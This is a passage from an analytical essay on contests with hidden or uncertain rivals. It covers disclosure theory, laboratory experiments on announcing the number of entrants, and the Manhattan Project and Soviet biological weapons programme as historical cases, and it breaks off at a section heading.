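Hiding B's value and hiding B's presence can also have opposite effects on total effort. *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014) considers an organizer who can reveal any amount of information about B's value in the same kind of contest. If that value can only be low or high, the organizer gets the most effort by revealing it when A is strong and hiding it when A is weak. But when the uncertainty is about B's presence, secrecy raises effort only if A is strong enough.

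When luck plays no part, contestants have less reason to reveal their strength. In *Information sharing in contests*, Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010) study an all-pay auction between two firms that do not know each other's valuation of the prize. They find that a firm deciding on its own does better to keep its valuation secret, whether or not its rival does the same. This is true even for a firm that already knows its valuation is high.

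For example, suppose every valuation from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the rival keeps its valuation secret. A firm that values the prize at 1 gains 0.50 on average if it hides its valuation and 0.37 if it reveals it. Averaged over all valuations, committing to reveal reduces a firm's expected gain by about a third.

The firms might still agree to exchange information, since Kovenock and colleagues find that doing so leaves their expected gains the same as if neither revealed anything. They would not agree if their private information were about something that affects the prize's value to both, such as demand for a new product. If they exchanged that information, both would value the prize equally and compete away all their gains.

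Ewerhart and Grünseis, in an earlier version of Ewerhart and Lareida's paper, describe their conclusion as the opposite of the one for all-pay auctions. The conclusions differ because luck affects the result more in a noisy contest than in an all-pay auction. In a noisy contest, a weak contestant that learns its rival is strong cuts its effort, because more effort will probably not change the outcome. In an all-pay auction, a strong bidder gains nothing from discouraging a weak one this way, because it can win for certain without revealing its own valuation, by bidding just above the most that the prize is worth to its rival.

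A contestant may also have to spend resources to reveal its strength, as in *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022), where a newcomer can demonstrate its talent to an incumbent before they compete. An earlier version of the paper notes that talented newcomers may sometimes want to pass for less talented ones. In equilibrium, however, newcomers show off only when they are exceptionally talented. Showing off also helps the incumbent, which can avoid wasting effort on a contest it will probably lose. Denter and colleagues point out that a social norm against showing off therefore raises total effort but makes the contest worse at selecting the more talented contestant.

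### Claiming to compete when one is not

If an announcement can make A leave, a firm that is not competing may also want to make one, perhaps because it hopes to enter the same market later or sells a product that A's project would replace. In the example with a fixed cost of 0.3V, A leaves only if it is at least 90% sure that B is active. If an absent B always claimed to be active, A's estimate would stay at 50% after hearing the claim, so even an active B could not make A leave by announcing. A leaves on hearing the claim only if an absent B makes it no more than about one time in ten.

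In *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, Paarporn and Brown (2022) work out how often a contestant should bluff about its strength. In a General Lotto game, two players divide their resources among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. One player, the signaller, has either a high or a low budget. It always signals "high" when its budget is high, and it chooses in advance how often to signal "high" when its budget is low. Its opponent sees the signal and then decides how many resources to buy.

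Suppose the battlefields are worth 1 in total and the signaller's budget is 1.2 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 otherwise. The opponent pays 0.45 per unit of resources. By Paarporn and Brown's formula, a signaller with the low budget should bluff 34% of the time. The opponent then hears "high" 80% of the time and gives it an 87% chance of being true, which is just enough to make fighting not worth the cost. If the signaller bluffed more often, the opponent would fight. Bluffing at this rate raises the signaller's average winnings from 0.47 without a signal to 0.87.

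The bluff works only because the signaller has committed to a rule that limits bluffing. Without that commitment, it would bluff whenever its budget was low, and the opponent would learn nothing from the signal. The low budget must also be above zero. If it were zero, the opponent could beat a bluffer with a tiny investment and would always make one. The signaller would then do best to send no informative signal because, on this calculation, an opponent unsure whether the signaller has any resources never invests more than one who knows the signaller's budget is high.

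A contestant that cannot commit to a rule needs evidence that would cost a bluffer more to produce than it would gain from the bluff. Suppose B has already built a prototype as part of its research. Showing it costs B little, but a firm without a project would have to build one from scratch. The demonstration is convincing if building the prototype would cost such a firm more than it would gain from A's withdrawal. A trusted third party's endorsement helps only if that party has examined the evidence, since Ewerhart and Lareida find that contestants ignore unverifiable claims even when a trustworthy mediator passes them on.

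Such evidence usually shows how strong a contestant is as well as that it is competing. An advanced prototype from B may convince A that it has a rival and will probably lose. A crude prototype proves that B is competing but also shows how far B has to go, so A may stay in a contest it would have left if it had learned only that it had a rival.

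## Laboratory experiments and auction data on unknown numbers of rivals

Economists test contest theory by paying people to compete. In a typical experiment, students at computer terminals each receive points that they can later exchange for money. They choose how many points to spend on trying to win a prize and keep the rest. The computer then draws a winner, with each subject's chance of winning based on their share of total spending, and starts the next round. After the last round, the experimenter pays everyone for one or a few rounds picked at random, so subjects have a reason to take every round seriously.

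In laboratory contests, spending represents effort, which researchers can rarely observe elsewhere. Liu (2021) notes in *Three Experimental Studies on the Design of Contests and Auctions* that the organizer of a real contest sees how well contestants perform but not how much time or work they put in. An experimenter records every point spent and controls the prize, the number of contestants and what they know.

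Subjects usually spend more than the equilibrium for risk-neutral contestants predicts. When the number of contestants is known, they often spend about one and a half times the predicted amount, and in some experiments more than double. When experimenters explain the contest as a raffle in which subjects buy tickets, subjects spend less at first and approach the prediction faster than when they are given a formula for their chances.

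Overspending is often too large to be a mistake about the number of rivals. In a lottery contest for a prize worth V, anyone who spends more than V/4 would gain more on average by spending exactly V/4, however many rivals there are and whatever they spend. If the prize is 120 points, the limit is 30. Someone who regularly spends 45 has either misunderstood how spending affects the odds or wants something besides a high average gain. (This and the other calculations below are original unless credited to a source.)

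### When a contestant may be alone

In *Contests with group size uncertainty*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017) tested a lottery contest in which each member of a fixed pool takes part independently with the same probability. They ran four versions, combining a smaller or larger pool with a lower or higher probability of taking part. Subjects chose their spending without knowing how many others were active. In theory, a larger pool raises individual spending when participation is unlikely and lowers it when participation is likely.

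The results largely matched the theory, both in how much subjects spent and in how their spending changed between versions. The experimenters found no evidence of overspending when a participant had a real chance of being alone. But subjects spent far more than predicted when the pool was large and each member was likely to take part, so that almost everyone had rivals.

The absence of overspending under uncertainty was surprising, because overspending is one of the most reliable findings in experiments with a known number of contestants. Uncertainty can therefore reduce spending by more than Myerson and Wärneryd's theorem implies, because the theorem compares spending in two equilibria, and here uncertainty also eliminated spending above the equilibrium level.

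Boosey and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that people misjudge probabilities and enjoy winning for its own sake. In their model, the joy of winning grows in proportion to the number of contestants, so winning among six brings three times as much joy as winning among two. The chance of winning falls in the same proportion, so the expected joy stays constant. A lone participant wins regardless of how much they spend, so joy gives them no reason to spend more. If people also overweight a small chance of being alone, they will spend less than the true odds warrant.

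### Announcing the number of entrants

A later experiment by Boosey and colleagues, published in 2020, let subjects decide whether to compete. The subjects were 216 students at Florida State University, in fixed groups of six. In each round, every subject received 120 points and could enter a lottery contest for a 120-point prize. Anyone who stayed out received a sure payment, the outside option, of 6 points in half of the sessions and 48 in the rest.

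In half of the sessions with each option, entrants learned how many had entered before choosing what to spend. In the other half, they never learned the number, even after the round ended. In equilibrium, disclosing the number affects neither the rate of entry nor expected total spending.

The next table shows behaviour in rounds 26 to 40, when subjects had plenty of practice. The theory's predictions assume equilibrium entry, but actual entry differed, so the table also shows what entrants would spend in equilibrium if everyone entered independently at the rate observed in that version.

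| | Option 6, announced | Option 6, concealed | Option 48, announced | Option 48, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rate, predicted | 77% | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Entry rate, actual | 57% | 48% | 37% | 36% |
| Spending per entrant, predicted | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Spending per entrant, predicted from actual entry | 22.9 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Spending per entrant, actual | 35.4 | 44.6 | 45.7 | 28.9 |
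| Total spending per group, predicted | 92 | 92 | 29 | 29 |
| Total spending per group, actual | 122 | 128 | 102 | 62 |

With the high outside option, entrants spent an average of 45.7 points when they knew how many had entered and 28.9 when they didn't, a statistically significant difference. With the low option, they spent 35.4 points when they knew the number and 44.6 when they didn't, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

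The four predictions based on actual entry lie within a point of one another, so differences in entry do not explain the differences in spending. Entrants spent 23% more than these predictions when the outside option was high and the number of entrants was concealed, and 55% to 93% more in the other versions. Average spending stayed below the 30-point limit only in the version with a high outside option and a concealed number.

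When the option was high, disclosure raised total spending per group by about two thirds, from 62 points to 102, even though entrants who learned they were alone spent nothing in 34 of 35 cases. When the option was low, total spending was almost the same under both policies. Boosey and colleagues conclude that an organizer who wants effort should announce the number of entrants when few are likely to enter, and that a regulator who regards the effort as waste should conceal that number.

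The data also allow a rough check of Myerson and Wärneryd's comparison between an uncertain number of contestants and a known one. With the high option and no disclosure, an average of 2.2 subjects entered and together spent 62 points. With the low option, when exactly two subjects entered and knew it, they spent about 92 points in total. Spending was thus a third lower under uncertainty, while theory predicts that it would be about a fifth lower than with a known number equal to the average. But the two totals come from different versions of the experiment, and the known pairs arose from subjects' own decisions to enter.

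### Who entered, and what they gained

Fewer subjects entered than predicted when the outside option was low, and more when it was high. In all four versions, the entry rate was closer than predicted to 50%, the rate that would result if people entered at random. Boosey and colleagues fitted a model in which people are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The model reproduced the entry rates well but predicted spending of about 51 points in both high-option versions, so it could not explain why concealment reduced spending to 28.9.

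With the low option, disclosure also increased entry from 48% to 57%, contrary to the theory. More risk-averse subjects were less likely to enter, but only when the low option was combined with concealment or the high option with disclosure. The experimenters suggest that when subjects give up little by entering, the main risk is not knowing how many rivals they face, while with the high option it is losing after giving up 48 points. Attitudes to risk did not explain how much entrants spent.

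Entering was a poor decision when the outside option was high, because anyone who stayed out received 48 points. Each round, a group's entrants could share at most a prize of 120 points, minus what they spent. This left an average of at most 8 points per entrant with disclosure and at most 27 without it.

### Joy of winning and entry regret

Under disclosure, subjects' spending depended on both the number of entrants and what the entrants had given up, whereas equilibrium spending depends only on the number. Boosey and colleagues report the percentages by which subjects exceeded equilibrium spending, and the figures in this table are calculated from those percentages.

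| Entrants, known | Equilibrium spending each | Actual, option 6 | Actual, option 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0 | 46 | 68 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 39 | 47 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 29 | 29 |

Two entrants who had each given up 48 points together spent about 135 points competing for a prize of 120. Each had an even chance of winning, so each lost about 8 points on average, in addition to the 48 they had given up. With five entrants, the size of the outside option no longer made a difference.

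Boosey and colleagues explain this with a combination of joy of winning and entry regret, which is felt after giving up a sure payment to compete and then losing. Regret makes winning more valuable, because a winner does not regret entering. It also makes spending more painful, because a loser regrets the points spent as well as the lost payment. Against one rival, the added value of winning has a strong effect because extra spending can still prevent a loss. In a crowded contest a loss is likely anyway, so the prospect of regretting the points spent reduces spending.

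In the model, an entrant who loses after spending x suffers an extra loss of η(x + ω), where ω is the outside option and η measures the strength of regret. Joy raises the value of winning among m contestants from V to V(1 + mW), where W measures its strength. Each contestant then spends

x = [(m − 1)/m²] · [V(1 + mW) + ηω] / [1 + η(m − 1)²/m²].

If W and η are zero, this is the ordinary lottery formula. The best fit to the two disclosure versions has W at 0.96 and η at 4.9. With these values, predicted spending for two entrants is 66 points with the high option and 43 with the low one, close to the actual 68 and 46.

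Joy of winning alone would produce the same overspending with both outside options, while regret alone could explain the difference between the options but not the general level of overspending. The experimenters also ran new disclosure sessions with an outside option of 16 points, where the model predicted the main features of behaviour, though less accurately. The model did worse when it was fitted to options of 6 and 16 and then used to predict behaviour at 48.

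The fitted values are hard to take literally. With W at 0.96, the joy of beating one rival is worth 231 points, almost twice the prize. Strong regret then has to offset most of this joy to bring predicted spending down to what subjects spent.

The model also mispredicts the effect of concealment, which it was not designed to explain. Subjects who did not know the number of entrants had given up the same 48 points and should have felt the same regret. When the formula is adapted to an unknown number of entrants and uses the fitted values and actual entry rates, it predicts spending of about 48 points with the high option and 32 with the low one. Subjects actually spent 28.9 points with the high option and 44.6 with the low one, so the predicted order is wrong.

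Boosey and colleagues attribute the low spending under concealment to the chance of being alone, as in their 2017 experiment. In equilibrium that chance is 27% with the high option and less than 0.1% with the low one, but at the actual entry rates it was about 11% and 4%. Such a small difference seems unlikely to cut spending by a third unless subjects thought it was larger. They may well have, since they never saw how many had entered. When the experimenters asked them before the last round, subjects guessed other people's spending fairly accurately, but not entry.

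### When the cost of effort curves

In theory, an organizer gets more total effort by announcing the number of entrants if each extra unit of effort costs less than the last, and by concealing it if each costs more. Jiao, Ke and Liu (2022) tested this prediction in *When to disclose the number of contestants* and found largely consistent results. The details here come from an earlier version of the study in Liu's thesis.

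The experimenters recruited 288 students at Wuhan University and assigned them at random to groups of three in each of 25 rounds. Each student started a round with 80 points and could pay 40 of them to enter a lottery contest for a prize of 100. Effort x cost x^(2/3), x or x^(4/3) points, and the experimenters tested each cost function both with the number of entrants announced and with it concealed. Each additional unit of effort costs less than the one before under the first function, and more under the last. Effort levels are not comparable between cost functions.

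| Cost of effort x | Predicted total, announced | Predicted total, concealed | Actual total, announced | Actual total, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^(2/3) | 182 | 148 | 336 | 284 |
| x | 27 | 27 | 41 | 42 |
| x^(4/3) | 11.8 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 18.6 |

When each additional unit of effort cost less than the last, disclosure raised total effort by 18%, a statistically significant increase. When every unit cost the same, disclosure made no significant difference. When each additional unit cost more, total effort was lower under disclosure, as predicted, but Liu could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

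This last result is weak evidence against the theory, because the experiment was too small to detect the effect. The theory predicts a difference of about 0.7 units of effort, which is a third of the standard error of Liu's estimate.

The significant result is also less clear than it looks. In theory, disclosure should affect only the effort of those who enter. In the version with cheaper extra effort, however, 69% of subjects entered under disclosure and 62% under concealment. That difference was not significant, but it amounts to about 11% more entrants, while effort per entrant rose by only about 6%. Most of the rise in total effort therefore came from higher entry, which the theory does not predict.

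A limit on spending may have hidden some of the effect on effort. Subjects had only 40 points left after paying the entry fee. In this version, two entrants who knew there were two of them should each have spent 37.5 points in equilibrium, so they had almost no room to overspend. When the number of entrants was concealed, each should have spent only 24 points, which left much more room to overspend.

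Liu compares the Wuhan sessions with a constant unit cost to the low-option version of the Florida experiment, where disclosure also made no difference. But entrants in those sessions gave up the same share of the prize as in Florida's high-option version, since 40 points out of 100 is the same proportion as 48 out of 120. The predicted chance of being alone was also similar, at about 25% in Wuhan and 27% in Florida. Yet announcing the number of entrants raised total spending by two thirds in the high-option version but did not raise it in Wuhan.

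The spending limit is one possible reason. Pairs in Florida who had given up the high option spent 56% of the prize each, whereas no one in Wuhan could spend more than 40%. Feedback also differed. The Wuhan students saw everyone's entry and effort after every round, even when the number of entrants had been concealed beforehand, so they could learn how often an entrant was alone. The large effect of disclosure in Florida has been found under only one set of conditions, and no one has yet repeated that experiment with a spending limit or fuller feedback.

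### Entry fees and sabotage

Contestants sometimes still overspend when they may be alone. Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022), in *Contests with entry fees*, had 120 subjects play six lottery contests in pools of two or three. The prize was 100 points, and the entry fee ranged from nothing to 110. Subjects chose whether to enter and how much to bid at the same time, so entrants never knew whether they had a rival. Entrants bid more than predicted at every fee.

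In equilibrium, an entrant should be alone about 60% of the time at a fee of 70, in pools of either size. In a pool of two, an entrant should bid 25 points when entry is free and 10 when the fee is 70. Actual bids fell only slightly as fees rose. Each subject faced each fee only once, whereas the subjects in Boosey and colleagues' 2020 results had already played 25 rounds with the same option. People may therefore need practice to learn to bid less when they might be alone.

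Duffy and colleagues also found that too many people entered when the fee was high. In theory, with pools of three, the organizer's revenue from fees and bids combined is highest at a fee of 11 points, but of the six fees tested, 40 points brought in the most.

*Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) reports a more recent experiment in which 196 subjects competed for a prize of €18. They could invest in their own performance or reduce everyone else's. A computer chose who took part from pools of three or five, selecting each subject with a probability of 25% or 75%. Every subject made decisions both with and without knowing the number of participants.

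Average effort did not differ reliably between disclosure and concealment, and sabotage was slightly higher under concealment in only one version. A participant's performance was their effort divided by one plus the sabotage they received. The group's total performance, however, was about 30% higher under concealment in the three versions where a participant had at least a 6% chance of being alone.

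The prize was equal to 200 points in the experiment's currency. In equilibrium, two contestants who know that there are two of them each invest 50 points in effort and 49 in sabotage, so each performs at a level of only 1. If three potential contestants each take part with probability 25%, someone who does not know the number should invest about 21.5 points in effort. If that person turns out to be alone, nobody sabotages them and the whole effort counts. A lone contestant who knew would have no reason to make any. (In the experiment such contestants still made some effort, because performance also increased a donation to charity.)

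Stäbler's subjects were often alone, but concealing the number of rivals did not reduce their effort, whereas it did in Florida with the high option. One likely reason is that their effort was already close to equilibrium when they knew the number, so there was no overspending for uncertainty to remove. They had also given up nothing to take part, so they had no reason to regret entering. According to Stäbler, a 2019 contest experiment by Diego Aycinena and Lucas Rentschler also found no significant difference between the two policies.

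### Auctions in which only the winner pays

Economists studied unknown numbers of bidders in ordinary auctions well before they ran these contest experiments. In *Resolving uncertainty about the number of bidders in independent private-value auctions* (1989), Douglas Dyer, John Kagel and Dan Levin ran laboratory sealed-bid auctions in which winners paid what they had bid. Concealing the number of bidders raised more revenue than revealing it, as theory predicts when bidders dislike risk.

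Aycinena and Rentschler (2018) let bidders decide whether to enter. According to Boosey and colleagues' summary, concealing the number of entrants again raised revenue in sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid their own bid, but lowered it in open auctions with a rising price. Both effects came from how people bid, not from how many entered.

Yunmi Kong's 2020 study of New Mexico oil and gas leases deals with firms that bid their own money. The state sold leases both by sealed bid and in open auctions. A firm with no rivals soon notices this in an open auction and pays only the minimum price, but in a sealed-bid auction it cannot see that it is alone, so it has a reason to bid more. Kong finds that sealed bids brought in more revenue and attributes this to risk-averse bidders who did not know how much competition they faced.

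These studies support the idea that people respond to possible rivals as well as actual ones. However, they don't show which direction the effect takes in contests, because caution raises bids when losers pay nothing but can reduce spending when losers also pay.

Learning that there are many rivals also affects auctions and contests differently, making bidders more aggressive and contestants less so. Suppose bidders in a sealed-bid auction are risk-neutral and each knows only its own valuation, with every valuation from 0 to 1 equally likely. A bidder offers half of its valuation against one rival and five sixths against five. In a lottery contest for a prize worth V, each participant spends 0.25V against one rival and 0.139V against five. The contest experiments are better evidence than auction data on research races or lobbying, where losers do not recover what they spend.

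### How far the findings carry over

The subjects in Florida and Wuhan were students, and the stakes were small. In the 2020 experiment, 60 points were worth one dollar, so the prize in each paid round was two dollars. A research laboratory that overspent by 90% in every race would run out of money, but subjects could keep overspending because the experimenter gave them new points each round.

This matters most for the claim that disclosure raises total spending. In a lottery contest with a constant unit cost, that effect comes entirely from departures from equilibrium. Announcing the number of entrants should therefore make no difference to expected total spending if experienced firms do not overspend, but it might add a great deal if they do. Boosey and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence of overspending outside the laboratory is hard to obtain, and point instead to signs such as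 excessive entry by entrepreneurs and unrealistic hopes of a career in sport. In one survey they cite, 26% of male athletes in the top division of American college sport said their families expected them to turn professional or reach the Olympics, but about 3% do.

Real contestants also know less than these subjects did. Everyone in the experiments knew the size of the pool, so a Florida student who entered knew they had at most five rivals. In the 2017 experiment, subjects also received the probability of each number of contestants given that they were participating themselves, and Stäbler did the same. These subjects therefore never had to work out what their own participation implied about the number of contestants. Myerson and Wärneryd's theorem depends on people making that inference correctly, which an experiment cannot test if it gives subjects the answer.

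In all of these contest experiments, each member of a pool faced the same rules and had the same information about the others. None of the experiments included a contestant who was certain to compete but whose rival might not exist, or let a contestant choose whether to reveal that it was competing. They therefore do not test the predicted gains from hiding in such a contest.

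## Hidden state programmes before AI: two historical cases

Governments have competed without knowing whether they had a rival, a situation that none of the laboratory experiments included. The United States and Britain set out to build an atomic bomb without knowing whether Germany was building one. Thirty years later, the Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme as the United States was dismantling its own, and many who worked on the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were only pretending to stop.

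Both situations resemble the hidden-rival example, in which A is certain to compete and B may be absent. In that example A spends 0.22V if it thinks there is a 90% chance that B is active, 0.11V if it thinks the chance is 50%, and less than 0.01V if it thinks the chance is 10%. A spends nothing once it knows that B is absent. (These figures and the other calculations below are original.)

### Fear of a German bomb

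Émigré physicists, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain, pressed for work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. *Always the Target*, published by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, describes this fear as the overriding reason leading scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb.

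The Allies knew that German scientists were studying uranium. According to HistoryNet, they also knew that this research had begun two years before their own, and that the Germans had quickly rebuilt a damaged plant in Norway that made heavy water, an ingredient for one type of reactor. They did not know whether the research had become a weapons programme (a question about presence) or how close such a programme might be to success (a question about strength).

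Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago plutonium laboratory, had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. In June 1942 he warned that if they knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. The warning also supported his request for faster work on the American bomb.

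American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production. The timing fits the prediction that a participant spends more when it thinks a rival is likely. But American scientists had also become more confident that a bomb was feasible, which made a German bomb seem more likely and an American one more worth building. Their growing confidence could have produced both the fear and the extra effort, even if the fear had no effect on the effort.

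At about the same time, German officials decided not to give the bomb priority. They thought it would take an immense effort that Germany could not make during the war, and they doubted that anyone else would succeed. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who later led the scientific search for the German project, told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away". Time reported that they had also believed the Allies were even further behind.

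The Germans therefore underestimated a hidden rival and made little effort, as A does when it thinks B is probably absent. It is unclear, however, how much American secrecy contributed to this. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* that much of the secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning about the bomb, but he found almost nothing published on whether it worked. He warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it did, since German officials might have received reports about the American project and not believed them, or believed them and still judged a bomb too expensive.

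### What the Allies found, and when

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. British agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, which seemed unlikely if he was running a secret weapons programme. They also saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require.

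General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he wrote that the Americans could not safely accept this "as a final conclusion" while definite possibilities remained. He wanted an explanation for repeated reports that Germany had enough uranium, and for German scientists' early interest in the subject.

Groves's memo is closer to the behaviour of contestants who cannot put odds on the number of rivals and prepare for the worst case. Such a contestant spends 0.25V as long as it cannot rule out an equal rival, even if its estimate of the danger falls. If Groves had followed the hidden-rival example, he would have cut back as a German bomb became less likely.

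Groves may also have wanted to continue for other reasons and found the uncertainty convenient. His superiors were already describing the race differently. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that it *had been* in a serious race with Germany early on.

The strongest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German documents, materials and physicists. They reached the university at Strasbourg in November 1944. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit, who later wrote that the papers there proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. His team also interviewed scientists and checked river water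 for radioactivity.

Goudsmit himself wanted further confirmation, and Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German materials and scientists. The Allies became certain they had no German rival only after they controlled the places where a rival programme could have been hidden.

### Why the Manhattan Project continued

The discovery at Strasbourg did not visibly slow the project. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

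In a lottery contest, a participant without rivals wins with no effort. If Germany was not building an atomic bomb, the United States had already won, provided its only goal was to prevent Hitler from having the sole bomb. It still needed to finish the bomb if it wanted a weapon to use against Japan or an advantage over the Soviet Union after the war.

These other motives were present well before November 1944. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if they planned to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, recalled in *Rotblat Account* that Groves said at a private dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

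The cost of continuing had also fallen, because by the end of 1944 the United States had paid for most of the huge plants that produced material for the bombs and could not recover that money by stopping. In the contest models, participants choose their effort all at once, whereas a participant in a long project who learns that a rival is absent can save only what remains to be spent.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb, so he no longer had a reason to stay. He had already begun to doubt that Germany could be ahead, given how long the work was taking even the Americans. In an account reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he nevertheless stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut, so it was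 uncertainty about their strength that kept him working.

Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who corresponded with Rotblat, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that Rotblat gave the Alsos findings as his reason for leaving. Groves's remark about the Soviets had shocked Rotblat but did not make him leave. As far as Bernstein knew, no other scientist left because of the findings.

Rotblat gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

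His colleagues also had little chance to discuss his decision. Security officers, who had compiled a false dossier accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets, insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. An organization that wants its members to keep working has reason to play down news that a rival has dropped out, much as a contest organizer who wants effort has reason to hide that only one contestant has entered.

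Rotblat's departure is a clear example of the predicted mechanism in one person, because he lost his motive when the rival disappeared, and he left. We cannot infer from it how much less the United States would have spent if it had known in 1942 what it learned in 1944. The same news might have had a much larger effect in 1942, when the government had not yet paid for the plants and the case for a bomb depended more on Germany.

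American officials overestimated Germany's progress towards a nuclear bomb, then underestimated the Soviet Union's. In a dissertation on American nuclear intelligence, Houghton writes that officials believed Germany was well ahead until they discovered otherwise in 1944. After the war they expected a Soviet bomb no earlier than 1953, but it came almost four years sooner.

### The American programme that ended

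The Soviet Union started a biological weapons programme in about 1928, and the United States began its own in 1943. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, according to a posting by the National Security Archive. The United States withdrew mainly because it placed little value on the prize, as Nixon's advisers considered the weapons impractical.

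The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, on 10 April 1972. Its leaders had approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to a paper by Milton Leitenberg for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The superpowers had dropped on-site inspections from the British draft of the convention, so neither could use the treaty to check on the other.

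Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants in the expanded programme. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. The programme's scientists used the new techniques of genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more suitable as weapons.

If Soviet leaders had cared only about keeping up with the United States, and had believed Nixon, they should have cut their programme. Either they did not believe him or they wanted the weapons for other reasons.

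### What Soviet officials believed

Ken Alibek, who became the second-ranking official at Biopreparat and defected in 1992, says he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement at all. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he explains that they had noticed a new army medical unit growing at Fort Detrick, the old centre of the American programme, and some of the former weapons scientists going to work there. Soviet intelligence had found no firm evidence of offensive work. But Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind a civilian purpose, and its staff assumed the American unit was doing the same.

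Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings about continuing American work. Some considered the briefings crude propaganda. The interviews are good evidence of what the scientists heard, but weaker evidence of why the leadership expanded the programme, because none of the scientists had clearance to know how their superiors made such decisions. The Soviet documents remain classified.

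Both Alibek and Zilinskas think the most senior intelligence officials knew the truth, but they infer this from how good Soviet intelligence was, and neither learned it from those officials. Alibek's account also needs checking where it goes beyond his own work. He describes a 1988 meeting about arming SS-18 missiles with anthrax and other agents, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that nobody ever completed or tested such a system.

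American intelligence may have strengthened the false belief. Starting in the late 1960s, it fed the Soviets reports of a secret American biological weapons programme, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the United States. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the Americans were being too clever.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake". But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, their view is that it *may* have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. In the hidden-rival example, a false claim by B to be active can only make an equal rival, A, spend more, unless A can save a fixed cost by withdrawing. Persuading A that B has a 90% chance of being active, instead of 50%, doubles A's spending. The Soviet leadership intensified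 its programme in January 1973, around the time it was receiving false reports, but it had already approved the expansion in 1971. No published Soviet document shows that the reports influenced either decision.

Soviet officials had other reasons to expand the programme. Zilinskas gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetic engineering and realized that the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Citing an American threat helped both men make their case, whether or not they believed the threat was real.

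Part of that threat concerned how strong American weapons might become. Smirnov could argue that if the Americans were secretly applying genetic engineering to weapons, they might soon have agents the Soviet Union could not match. A 1970 article in an American army journal had discussed weapons that would harm only particular ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of official policy, because a similar article in the Soviet Union would have reflected official policy.

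This makes it plausible that doubts about a hidden rival helped sustain the Soviet programme, at least among the people who worked on it. The evidence cannot show how large the programme would have been without those doubts. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not establish the programme's motives, or even whether its main target was the United States, China or Europe.

### Trying to prove an absence

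In December 1991 Alibek and other Soviet experts visited four American sites. At Fort Detrick they insisted on inspecting a building they suspected was a weapons test chamber. They found a pile of grey powder, which a colonel tasted and confirmed was road salt. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, another officer climbed a water tower to check that it was really a water tower.

Alibek gradually stopped believing that the Americans were hiding something. The Fort Detrick laboratory had two anthrax specialists, whereas the Soviet programme had two thousand. At other sites he saw rusted doors and a dusty notebook whose last entries dated from 1973. The military members of the delegation saw the same buildings and remained suspicious.

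Their reaction may have been rational. An inspection that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a programme that existed. Suppose a visitor is 80% sure that a programme exists. If the visitor thinks an inspection would miss it 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to 44%. If the visitor thinks the hosts could hide it 90% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 78%. Soviet officers knew how well their own side had prepared its laboratories for foreign visitors, so they had reason to expect the same of the Americans.

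### How the Soviet programme came to light

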